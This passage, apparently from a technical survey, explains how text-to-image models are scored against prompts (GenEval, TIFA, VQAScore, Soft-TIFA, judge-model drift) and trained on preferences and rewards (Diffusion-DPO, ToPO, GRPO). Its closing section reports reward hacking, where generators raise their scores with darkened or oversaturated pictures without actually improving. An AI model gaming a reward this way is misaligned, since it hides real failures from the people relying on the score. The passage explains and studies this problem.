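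GenEval worked well on the pictures of its time. Ghosh and colleagues had five people judge each of 1,200 pictures, two-thirds made by image generators and one-third found by searching real pictures. GenEval agreed with people 83% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore agreed with people 80% of the time, even with the best cutoff for each task, and did 22 points worse than GenEval on counting.

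### TIFA: asking questions about the picture

GenEval can check only what its detector and colour classifier recognise. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, replaced these fixed checks with questions, which can be about anything:

1. The language model GPT-3 lists the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each, such as "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?"
2. Another language model answers the questions from the prompt alone. If its answer differs from GPT-3's, the program drops the question. People checked 1,000 of the remaining questions and found only seven unreasonable.
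3. A VQA model answers the questions from the picture.

The score is the share of N questions for which the VQA model's answer âᵢ matches the expected answer aᵢ:

TIFA = (1/N) Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. With one question per atom, the bicycle picture gets 5/7, or 0.71.

On 800 pictures, TIFA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings of how well picture and prompt matched, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. The result depends heavily on the VQA model. The best of five gave the same answer as people to 84.5% of the questions. With the worst, agreement fell to 76.1% and TIFA's correlation with the ratings fell to 0.49. When the best model gave an unexpected answer, which TIFA counts as a failure, the picture was wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

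A language model can also leave something out when it turns a prompt into a list of checks. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) used a recent model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to make similar lists. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed them and found them complete for 98% of the prompts in *GenEval 2*, which follow a template, but for only 74% of DrawBench's more varied prompts.

If a picture has no cows, a VQA model might still answer "yes" when asked whether the cows are plastic. TIFA's human raters were told to treat every property of a missing object as missing too. Davidsonian Scene Graph, which Jaemin Cho and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds such dependencies into the questions, so the question about plastic counts only if there are cows. The bicycle picture has both kinds of object, so its score would stay at 5/7.

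### VQAScore: one question about the whole prompt

VQAScore needs no list of questions. It puts the whole prompt into a single question and takes the probability that the VQA model gives to the answer "yes":

VQAScore = P("yes" | picture, "Does this image show four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows?").

The probability carries more information than a yes or no, because an uncertain judge can give a score such as 0.6. For the bicycle picture, it should be close to 0. But the judge has to check seven things in one step, and a user who sees a low score can't tell which of them failed.

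### Soft-TIFA: one probability for each atom

Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues introduced with *GenEval 2*, combines the two ideas. A template produces one question per atom, so nothing gets left out, and the score uses the probability of each correct answer. This is how the judge, Qwen3-VL, answered for the bicycle picture:

| Question | Correct answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Are there any bicycles? | yes | 0.99 |
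| How many bicycles? | four | 0.00000008 |
| What colour are the bicycles? | white | 0.99 |
| Are there any cows? | yes | 0.99 |
| How many cows? | three | 0.00000005 |
| Are the cows plastic? | yes | 0.99 |
| Are the bicycles in front of the cows? | yes | 0.99 |

There are two ways to average the probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

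The arithmetic mean is 0.71, close to the share of atoms the picture meets. The geometric mean is 0.01 because one factor near zero lowers the whole product. This is close to the score of 0 that the picture as a whole should get.

The difference matters when comparing models. Suppose two models each make seven pictures, each picture is checked against seven atoms, and the judge gives 0.99 to every atom a picture meets and 0.0000001 to every atom it misses. Model A's pictures each miss one atom, while Model B makes six perfect pictures and one that misses all seven atoms.

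| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms met | 86% | 86% |
| Prompts fully met | 0% | 86% |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Geometric mean | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The arithmetic mean can't tell the models apart, while the geometric mean shows that only Model B produces usable pictures.

The geometric mean differs from the probability that the whole picture is right, which would be the plain product of the atom probabilities if the judge's answers were independent and its probabilities accurate. Taking the nth root makes prompts of different lengths comparable. Seven atoms at 0.95 each give a product of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.95. The root also reduces the penalty for a missing atom. If the judge is less certain and gives the one missing atom 0.01, Model A's geometric mean rises from 0.10 to 0.51, although every picture still fails. The penalty is also smaller on longer prompts. With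 the original probabilities, one missing atom reduces the score to 0.005 on a three-atom prompt but only to 0.20 on a ten-atom prompt.

This helps explain why the geometric mean overstated how often pictures met the whole prompt for all eight models in the study. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6, but people found only 31.0% of its pictures fully correct. The arithmetic mean was within two points of human atom-level accuracy for the six strongest models, though it overrated the two weakest by five and seven points.

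### How GenEval drifted away from human judgment

By 2025 GenEval had become a standard test, and papers often reported beating the previous best model by 2 or 3 points. In December 2025 Kamath and colleagues published an audit of it. They collected 23,226 human annotations of pictures from eight models, with three people checking each picture, and compared the majority verdicts with GenEval's.

The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest and covers only pictures made without prompt rewriting. The last column is a new calculation, explained below.

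| Model | GenEval score | Human score | Gap | Gap if GenEval's error rate were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
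| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 14.7 |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of people's for the two oldest models but 17.7 points too low for the newest. It also ranked Gemini below Bagel and Qwen-Image, while people ranked Gemini first.

With prompt rewriting, people gave Gemini 96.7% and the other three newest models about 95%. The test was saturated, with almost no room left for the best models to improve. People judged that the models failed about one simple prompt in twenty, and the differences between them were too small to mean much on 553 prompts. GenEval's own scores for these four models ranged from 80 to 87, which hid the saturation by suggesting that they still failed about one prompt in six and that Qwen-Image was well ahead of FLUX.1-dev. A new model could gain several points just by drawing objects in a way the detector recognised more easily.

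Kamath and colleagues trace the drift to the detector, which was trained on COCO photographs from before the era of image generators. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people. When Bagel drew one in a different style, the detector labelled it a bench. The detector also labelled a toothbrush a bird when Bagel had correctly placed it above a bus, probably because COCO shows toothbrushes in bathrooms and hands, and birds in the sky. Newer generators are trained partly on synthetic pictures, so their style has moved further from COCO.

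This explanation is plausible, but much of the gap would have appeared even if the detector handled new pictures as well as old ones. Suppose GenEval wrongly rejects a share e of correct pictures and wrongly accepts the same share of incorrect ones. If people judge a share h of a model's pictures correct, the gap is

h·e − (1 − h)·e = e(2h − 1).

The two kinds of error cancel when about half the pictures are correct, but when nearly all are correct, false rejections outnumber false acceptances because there are few bad pictures to accept. GenEval's 83% agreement with people in 2023 suggests an e of about 0.17, which gives the predicted gaps in the last column of the table. These are fairly close to the actual gaps, although Gemini's gap is larger than predicted and those of Bagel and Qwen-Image are smaller.

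The equal error rates are an assumption, and Kamath and colleagues published totals instead of picture-by-picture agreement, so their table can't separate the two causes. Either way, a scorer that seems accurate while models are mediocre can become badly misleading once the models are good.

Mun and colleagues found the same problem in 2026. Their system, EPIC, repeatedly checks and corrects pictures from FLUX.2 klein. It scored 90.0 on GenEval, which rejected 227 of its pictures. When they had GPT-5.5 review the rejected pictures, it accepted 190 of them (84%).

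| Task | Rejected by GenEval | Accepted by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 3 | 3 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Colour | 41 | 29 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Colour binding | 90 | 75 |

The six example prompts in the earlier table all come from these disputed pictures. GenEval detected no backpack and only two of the three apples, and classified the green tennis racket as brown. If GPT-5.5 was right every time, EPIC's score would rise from 90 to about 98. That is an upper estimate, because GPT-5.5, itself a model, may have been too lenient and didn't review the pictures GenEval had accepted.

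### How well the newer judges agree with people

Kamath and colleagues compared scorers by AUROC, the chance that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen correct picture above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results for *GenEval 2* with four judge models.

| Judge model | TIFA | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA, arithmetic | Soft-TIFA, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
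| Qwen2-VL | 89.8 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.0 | 88.1 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 91.6 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 91.2 | 88.4 | 90.6 |

The geometric version of Soft-TIFA did best with all three Qwen judges. With the newest, Qwen3-VL, it scored 94.5, compared with 92.4 for VQAScore, but most of that advantage came from pictures made with rewritten prompts. On the other pictures, Soft-TIFA scored 94.2 and VQAScore scored 93.5. With GPT-4o as the judge, VQAScore was slightly ahead, so dividing the prompt into atoms doesn't always help.

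AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be good even when the scores are much too high, as they were for Gemini.

Newer judges can drift too. With VQAScore, each Qwen judge did well on image generators released before it and increasingly badly on later ones. This is better evidence than the GenEval totals that changes in picture style make judges less accurate, because AUROC doesn't automatically fall when more pictures are correct. Soft-TIFA declined less. Kamath and colleagues suggest that short questions about single atoms are less sensitive to style, but they expect that Soft-TIFA may also drift over a longer period.

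*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide whether each picture meets each listed demand. To check Gemini's decisions, five people judged 1,200 combinations of picture and demand, using pictures from ten models. Gemini agreed with the majority on 86% of them, while a person compared with the majority of the other four agreed on 94.8%.

The 86% sounds better than it is, because most of the demands were met and a judge that usually answered "yes" would often be right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

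κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Gemini's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.53, while individual people averaged 0.78. Gemini's score implies that random answers with the same mix of yes and no would have agreed with people about 70% of the time.

Gemini rejected 95 demands that people considered met and accepted 73 that they considered unmet. Based on people's scores for the ten models, about 990 demands were met and 210 were not. Gemini therefore wrongly rejected about 10% of the met demands and wrongly accepted about 35% of the unmet ones. The second figure matters more to anyone checking whether a picture breaks its specification.

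Gemini nevertheless ranked the ten models almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.96. Only FLUX.2-dev moved by more than one place, ranked fourth by people and sixth by Gemini. But the models were easy to rank because they differed so much, meeting between 61% and 94% of the demands. Even Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older judge with a κ of only 0.21, produced a ranking that correlated with people's at 0.90. Wang and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6 as the judge, and it agreed with people on 87% of the decisions, barely more than Gemini did.

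*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) had much weaker results. It combined a language model that lists the prompt's demands with a detector that can search for any named object, whereas GenEval's detector has a fixed vocabulary. Four people rated 500 pictures from 1 to 5. SANEval's scores had a correlation of 0.222 with the rounded average ratings, and GenEval's had a correlation of −0.030, essentially zero.

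SANEval's correlation fell to 0.104 when Pramanik and colleagues used the exact averages, so even its small advantage is uncertain. Its object detection is more accurate than its scores, with 96.6% of the boxes correct in a manual check of 24,012 detections. But that check couldn't reveal objects the detector had missed, and the scoring rules may not match how people weigh errors. For example, a picture with the wrong number of suitcases gets half marks whether it has one too many or ten too many.

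GenEval's near-zero result is also consistent with its 83% agreement in 2023, because Pramanik and colleagues used newer generators and a five-point scale, and two of their five categories were shape and texture, which GenEval wasn't designed to check. For the FineGRAIN results on colour, shape and texture binding, Hayes and colleagues had people grade the pictures instead of an automated judge.

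### Hard to draw, easy to check

A good test prompt should be hard for the generator but easy for the model that judges its pictures. Kamath and colleagues argue that a fixed benchmark can lose this balance because its judge stays the same while generators improve. Writing harder prompts may not restore it, since both kinds of model have trouble with crowded scenes and unusual relations between objects. On verbs such as "chasing", four recent generators averaged 65% when people scored them but 31% under Soft-TIFA, an automatic scoring method. A generator could therefore get much better at drawing a sheep chasing a pig without its Soft-TIFA score rising much.

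*UniGenBench++* shows a similar pattern in how Gemini's judgments compare with people's. Over half of the disagreements involved demands with several conditions or ambiguous relations and actions. Gemini agreed with people on 90% of demands about style but 80% of those about logical reasoning. People also agreed less with each other on logical reasoning, so some of these demands may have no clear answer.

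*GenOlympiad* makes hard questions easier by marking the evidence on the picture. For a prompt that asks for 23 dice adding up to 131, its method works as follows:

1. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers the easy questions that every picture has to pass first.
2. The judge locates the dice, and the program draws a box around each one.
3. The judge checks the boxes one at a time. If some are wrong, the program tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
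4. The judge reads the number on each die.
5. An ordinary computer program counts the boxes and adds up the numbers.

For the prompt about a compass needle pointing at the setting sun, the program instead extends a line from the needle, outlines the sun and calculates whether the line meets the outline. The judge answers only small questions, such as whether a box contains a die, and the program does the counting and geometry.

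In *GenOlympiad*, Hu and colleagues compared the judge's answers with people's answers to 117 hard questions. When the judge answered from the picture alone, it agreed with people on 80 questions, or 68.4%. With marked evidence, it agreed on 107, or 91.5%. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.6 or GPT-4.1 changed few verdicts. But the people answered the benchmark's own questions, so the study did not test whether those questions covered everything in the prompt.

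The method requires an average of 59.5 calls to the judge per picture. Dropping the pictures whose evidence the judge can't mark avoids bad verdicts, but it also removes some of the most jumbled pictures. Models with lower strict scores tended to have more of their pictures dropped (a correlation of −0.92), so if the dropped pictures would mostly have failed, the published scores overstate how well the weak models do.

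### What the scores leave out

Most of the scorers miss things that the prompt doesn't mention, such as colour that leaks onto an unmentioned tablecloth, or furniture and scenery that a prompt rewriter adds. Soft-TIFA would give full marks to a picture of four white bicycles, three plastic cows and an unrequested elephant, because none of its seven questions is about elephants. GenEval checks only the objects in the prompt. VQAScore measures whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, which it still does with the elephant added. SANEval reports extra objects, such as five suitcases instead of three, but its detector searches only for the kinds of object that the prompt names.

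A rule against unrequested content would be hard to write. Every picture needs some background, and someone who asks for bicycles and cows probably doesn't mind grass but would mind an elephant. Which additions are acceptable depends on what the user wanted, and that may not be clear from the prompt.

Most of these scorers also leave out quality on purpose. Under the GenEval audit's instructions, a picture of two dogs satisfies "two dogs" even if one dog has two faces. People rated quality in a separate question, so such defects didn't lower the score for matching the prompt. This makes adherence easier to measure, but people may not want a picture that gets a perfect score.

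Human scores also depend on conventions. The audit's instructions counted a burger as a sandwich, defined left and right from the viewer's position, and accepted an object as "above" another if it was higher either in the scene or on the canvas. GenEval's geometric rules are stricter in places and would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two bounding boxes overlap too much. Some of the gap between GenEval's scores and people's may therefore come from different rules about what the words mean, even when the detector recognises every object.

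## Tuning on human choices between pictures

An image generator first learns from captioned pictures. Many developers then train it further on people's choices between two generated pictures, a stage known as preference tuning. People choose for many reasons besides how well a picture matches the prompt.

### What one choice records

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used public set of human choices between pictures, collected through a web app that let anyone generate pictures for free. The user types a prompt, sees two pictures, and picks one or declares a tie. A new picture then replaces the rejected one. The app stores the prompt, the pictures and the user's judgment, but not the reason for it. The second version of the set has 851,293 pairs, excluding ties.

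Suppose the prompt is "three apples on a table". One picture shows four glossy apples in warm evening light, and the other shows three apples, slightly blurred, in flat light. Many people would pick the first, and some annotation rules encourage this. *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) told annotators to choose a clearly better-looking picture if the other one matched the prompt "only slightly better", and an annotator could easily count one extra apple as a slight difference.

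The usual model of such choices, called Bradley–Terry, gives each picture a score r for its overall appeal. The chance that a person prefers picture 1 to picture 2 is

P = s(r₁ − r₂), where s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Suppose a prompt asks for three apples, and good looks add 1.5 to a picture's score while the right number of apples adds 1. An attractive picture with four apples then beats a plain one with three 62% of the time.

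With these invented numbers, the choices also carry some information about counting. If the picture with the right count is the better-looking one half the time, it wins 65% of the time overall, while the better-looking picture wins 77% of the time. Training on many such pairs should therefore favour the right count, but favour good looks more.

The problem is worse for large numbers. If a generator draws the requested number 10% of the time, both pictures are wrong in 81% of pairs, and exactly one is right in only 18%. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *When Preference Labels Fall Short* that a label only records which picture is better, so when both have flaws it doesn't show what a good one would look like.

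In *Seeing Through Preferences*, Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026) used a language model to infer principles to explain the choices in several preference sets. Of the 56 principles it produced for Pick-a-Pic, 14 concerned the prompt or the requested style, 16 concerned lighting and colour, and 10 concerned composition. These are counts of principles, so they don't show how often the prompt determined a choice. Kirstain and colleagues found a similar mixture when they trained a model, PickScore, to predict people's choices. PickScore often picked prettier pictures than CLIP did, and these were sometimes less faithful to the prompt.

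### From a choice to a training loss

Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, trains a generator directly on these pairs. It adapts a method for language models from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Call the prompt c, the preferred picture x⁺ and the rejected one x⁻. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Start from the choice model, P = s(r(c, x⁺) − r(c, x⁻)). Nobody knows r.
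2. Suppose that tuning should produce pictures with a high r, but with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model p_ref. The best compromise is p(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(c, x)/β) / Z(c), where Z(c) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Solve this for r: r(c, x) = β log[p(x|c)/p_ref(x|c)] + β log Z(c).
4. Put this into the choice model. Both pictures have the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel, leaving P = s(β log[p(x⁺|c)/p_ref(x⁺|c)] − β log[p(x⁻|c)/p_ref(x⁻|c)]). Training minimises −log P, which no longer contains r.
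5. A diffusion model can't easily compute p(x|c), because countless denoising paths lead to the same picture. Diffusion-DPO therefore compares whole paths and averages over them. Since −log s is a convex function, moving the average outside it gives an upper bound on the loss, as *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) sets out. The method also replaces the model's own paths with ordinary noising, which is easy to sample.
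6. The log-probability of a path is a sum over its steps, so training can pick one step at random. At that step, the comparison of probabilities reduces to a comparison of errors in predicting the noise.

Let e(x) be the squared error of the model in training when it predicts the noise added to picture x, and e_ref(x) the error of a frozen copy of the original model. The loss for one pair is

L = −log s(k · {[e_ref(x⁺) − e(x⁺)] − [e_ref(x⁻) − e(x⁻)]}),

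where k combines β with constants for the number of steps and the noise level.

The first square bracket measures how much better the model has become than the original at restoring the preferred picture, and the second measures the same for the rejected picture. The loss falls when the first grows relative to the second, so the loss can fall even if the model gets worse at restoring both pictures, as long as it gets worse faster at the rejected one. The frozen copy serves as a baseline because some pictures are harder to restore than others whatever the prompt. The function s reduces the effect of pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. With a larger β, a smaller departure from the original model is enough to fit the labels.

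In the apple example, the loss trains the model to restore four apples when the prompt says "three", and to get relatively worse at restoring three. The formula doesn't record that the number was wrong or that the person chose the picture for its light. The label determines only which picture goes in which bracket. As in ordinary training, the extra apple affects the loss only through its pixels.

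### Giving some words more weight

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToPO*, tried to direct each label to the parts of the pictures that matter. Their method, Token-Oriented Preference Optimization, keeps the Diffusion-DPO loss but gives its terms unequal weights:

1. Add the same noise to both pictures and have the frozen model predict it, at four noise levels.
2. At each location, take the difference between the errors on the two pictures. A large difference suggests that the pictures differ there in a way the model responds to.
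3. Use these differences to weight locations and denoising steps.
4. Use the cross-attention maps of the preferred picture to find the words whose regions contain the largest differences, then give those regions extra weight.

The method also adds a small term that keeps the model's predictions for a blend of the two pictures closer to its predictions for the preferred one.

In a test with 300 artificial cases, the words for the requested colour, shape or texture received 26 to 40% more weight than comparable words. Number words received 6% less and spatial words 8% less, though neither difference was statistically clear. This makes sense, since "red" can describe a specific part of the picture, such as the surface of an apple, while "three" doesn't.

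The weights also don't change the direction of training. If the preferred picture wrongly shows four apples, putting more weight on the apples could reinforce the wrong count.

### Does adherence improve?

Xu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and SDXL (2023), both far behind current systems. The first table gives GenEval scores, the percentage of pictures that pass. "Winners only" is a model trained to imitate only the preferred pictures. ToPO training started from that model for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from the plain model for SDXL.

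| GenEval task | SD 1.5 | SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | SD 1.5, winners only | SD 1.5, ToPO | SDXL | SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | SDXL, ToPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Two objects | 41.2 | 43.4 | 54.0 | 54.8 | 79.6 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| Counting | 37.2 | 39.4 | 41.3 | 49.7 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 49.2 |
| Colour | 75.5 | 79.3 | 81.4 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 90.7 |
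| Position | 5.0 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 16.8 |
| Colour binding | 6.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 26.5 | 29.8 | 29.4 |
| Average | 43.8 | 45.9 | 48.8 | 50.9 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 61.7 |

Ordinary Diffusion-DPO raised the average by 2.1 points on the older model and 1.3 on SDXL. SDXL improved most on drawing both objects. It did worse on colour by three pictures in 376 and on position by eight in 400, but these losses could be chance. A better base model helped far more than preference tuning, with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scoring about 16 points higher than SDXL in the GenEval audit.

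The second table shows scores out of 100 on T2I-CompBench, which uses different prompts and scorers.

| T2I-CompBench category | SD 1.5 | SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | SD 1.5, winners only | SD 1.5, ToPO | SDXL | SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | SDXL, ToPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 37.5 | 40.3 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 62.8 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| Shape | 37.2 | 38.4 | 43.1 | 45.8 | 48.8 | 53.8 | 54.0 |
| Texture | 42.0 | 42.4 | 47.7 | 51.8 | 55.9 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
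| Counting | 45.1 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 51.1 | 54.0 | 53.7 |
| Spatial relations | 10.7 | 13.1 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 21.8 | 22.6 | 22.5 |
| Other relations | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 31.4 | 31.6 | 31.9 | 32.0 |

Here Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's scores for colour and texture by about nine points each, but raised counting by only three and spatial relations by less than one. So preference tuning can improve how well a model follows a prompt, but mostly for properties visible on an object's surface. ToPO's extra weights added almost nothing to these gains on SDXL.

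Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 to imitate the pictures people preferred worked better than Diffusion-DPO in every category, but the same training lowered SDXL's GenEval average from 57.8 to 54.6. This is probably because many Pick-a-Pic pictures came from generators better than Stable Diffusion 1.5, but few came from generators better than SDXL. Some of the apparent benefit of human choices may therefore come from copying a stronger model.

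On the older model, ToPO itself therefore accounts for the rise from 48.8 to 50.9, not the full rise from 45.9. Its larger gain in counting, from 41.3 to 49.7, is fragile. Xu and colleagues ran ten variants with different weights or settings, and none scored above 45.3 on counting. With 320 pictures per score, chance alone could move a result by about five points. ToPO's SDXL scores for counting and colour binding also don't correspond to whole numbers of pictures, so they may contain small errors.

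Sixteen participants compared SDXL pictures without knowing which method had made them. They preferred ToPO to Diffusion-DPO in 70.7% of comparisons for visual appeal and 65.3% for faithfulness to the prompt. The study didn't compare Diffusion-DPO with plain SDXL.

### Preferred pictures against damaged copies

Bansal and colleagues kept the same loss but changed the training pairs. They started with OpenPref, a set of 7,459 human choices between pictures from FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. For each choice, they kept the preferred picture, dropped its rival, and made 100 damaged copies of the preferred one using effects such as blur, colour shifts, swirls and erased patches. They used two scoring models to remove copies that scored too close to the original, then kept a varied subset of the rest. Finally, they trained the generator with the original as the winner and the remaining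 copies as losers.

To test adherence, they had a judge model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rank three pictures for each of 500 prompts by how well they matched the request.

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Ranked first |
|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 29.8% |
| Diffusion-DPO on the original human pairs | 26.4% |
| Diffusion-DPO on the filtered pairs | 43.8% |

The untuned model came first on 17 more prompts than the one tuned on ordinary pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. The result is better evidence that ordinary tuning failed to help than that it did harm. The tuning was also brief, at about 300 training steps. When three people ranked pictures for 100 prompts from the same benchmark, the untuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 again beat the ordinary DPO version, by 21.7% to 15.7%, but for SDXL the ordinary DPO version beat the untuned one.

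It is harder to explain why the filtered pairs worked. A blurred or swirled copy usually contains the same number of apples as the original, so a model can learn little about counting from these pairs. Only 14% of the principles that the language model inferred from them concerned the prompt or style, compared with 31% for the original OpenPref pairs. Yet the judge ranked the model tuned on the filtered pairs first for adherence. Perhaps clearer pictures make the requested objects easier to recognise, or perhaps the judge favours higher-quality pictures even when instructed to assess adherence to the prompt. Automatic question-based scores also rose, which fits either explanation.

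There is less evidence on newer models. Chen and colleagues applied Diffusion-DPO to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a 2024 model, using the Pick-a-Pic pairs. All four of their preference scores rose, but a measure of image quality fell from 4.09 to 3.96. They didn't check atoms separately, so their results don't show whether adherence improved. The original Pick-a-Pic pictures came from older generators, so a newer model may already produce better pictures than many of the ones people preferred.

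### Asking about adherence separately

The people who design the annotation decide whether a label mixes accuracy with appearance. *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023) asked people only to label each picture "good" or "bad" by whether it matched its prompt, using simple requests such as "two green dogs in a city". Raters following that instruction would label the plain picture of three apples "good" and the handsome picture of four "bad".

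Later datasets collect several judgments on each pair of pictures. In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), annotators compared 918,315 pairs and separately judged aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt, and overall quality. A developer could use the judgment on prompt match to pick the winner and leave the Diffusion-DPO loss unchanged. The apple pictures would then go in the correct terms of the loss. But for a prompt with seven atomic requirements, that judgment still doesn't show which ones the losing picture missed.

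*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) comes closest to recording which atom a picture violates. Its annotators scored match with the prompt separately from aesthetics and plausibility, marked where the picture departed from the prompt, and listed the words it failed to satisfy. For the apples, they could mark the word "three" and put a point on the extra apple. A method like ToPO could use those marks to set its weights instead of inferring them from the frozen model's errors, but it would still need a pair whose winner has the right count.

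Such detailed labels take more work per picture, so researchers are interested in having models write them. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) uses a model to label several aspects of preference and reports that training on these labels improved how well pictures matched prompts that combine several demands. However, a labeling model that miscounts apples will put some of its mistakes into the labels, and a generator trained on them may learn those mistakes.

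## Reinforcement learning on a score: repair or concealment

Preference tuning methods such as Diffusion-DPO learn from existing pairs of pictures. In reinforcement learning, the model draws new pictures during training, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The program can be an object detector, a judge model, or a reward model trained on human choices.

A rising score can mean that the model has become better at drawing four bicycles, which is a repair. It can also mean that the model has learned to score well while people still count five bicycles in its pictures, or while something the score doesn't cover gets worse. This is called reward hacking, and it conceals failures.

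The usual method is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers first developed for language models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted it to flow-matching image generators in *Flow-GRPO*. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, counted more than 200 papers in the work that followed.

### One group, step by step

For the prompt "four bicycles", one round of training goes as follows:

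1. The model draws a group of pictures. Flow-GRPO uses 24.
2. A scorer gives each picture i a reward rᵢ. Flow-GRPO's reward for counts is 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested.
3. The program turns each reward into an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the group.
4. The update makes the denoising steps that led to pictures with positive advantages more likely, and those that led to pictures with negative advantages less likely.

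Take a group of only four pictures. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.177.

| Picture | Bicycles drawn | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| B | 5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 0.50 | −1.41 |

The model therefore learns to draw more pictures like A and fewer like D. B and C are both wrong, but they have no effect because their scores are average for the group.

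In step 4, training maximises this quantity, averaged over pictures and denoising steps:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − βD.

Here ρ is the probability of a denoising step under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the image. The clip removes any further gain once that probability has moved by more than a fraction ε in the desired direction, which keeps each update small. D measures how far the model has moved from the original, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

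Every denoising step of a picture gets the same advantage. The formula doesn't separate the two extra bicycles in picture D from the rest of the picture, so the update also discourages the steps that drew its good wheels. Over many groups this effect should average out, because good wheels appear in high-scoring pictures too.

Flow-matching models normally follow a fixed path from their starting noise to the picture, so their steps have no probabilities for reinforcement learning to adjust. Liu and colleagues add random noise at every step and correct for it, so the model still produces the same range of pictures overall. They also train on pictures made in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which makes training more than four times as fast. These pictures are rougher but still good enough to compare with each other.

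### When a tiny difference counts in full

Suppose instead the scorer is a reward model for general appeal, and it gives four nearly identical pictures 0.301, 0.300, 0.300 and 0.299. The standard deviation is 0.0007, so the advantages are again +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A difference of 0.001, which may be noise, has the same influence as a whole bicycle did in the first group.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for much of the reward hacking in GRPO. When they trained a model on scores from UnifiedReward, a general-purpose reward model, the scores kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark. Training on HPSv2, which predicts human preferences, produced oversaturated colours. Each reward model presumably has a slight bias towards such pictures. When the pictures hardly differ in other ways, dividing by a small standard deviation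 lets that bias determine the update.

Their remedy replaces the scores with win rates. A second kind of reward model compares the pictures in a group two at a time, and each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four pictures and consistent comparisons, the win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

Wang and colleagues argue that this spreads the rewards out, but the next step divides by the standard deviation again, which gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Those are about as large as before, however alike the pictures are. The benefit must therefore come from a more reliable ranking, and they do argue that it is easier to judge which of two similar pictures is better than to score each one accurately. They report a 5.84% overall gain on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, which is scored by a Gemini model. A consistent bias in the comparison model would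 still affect the ranking.

### Training on GenEval's own score

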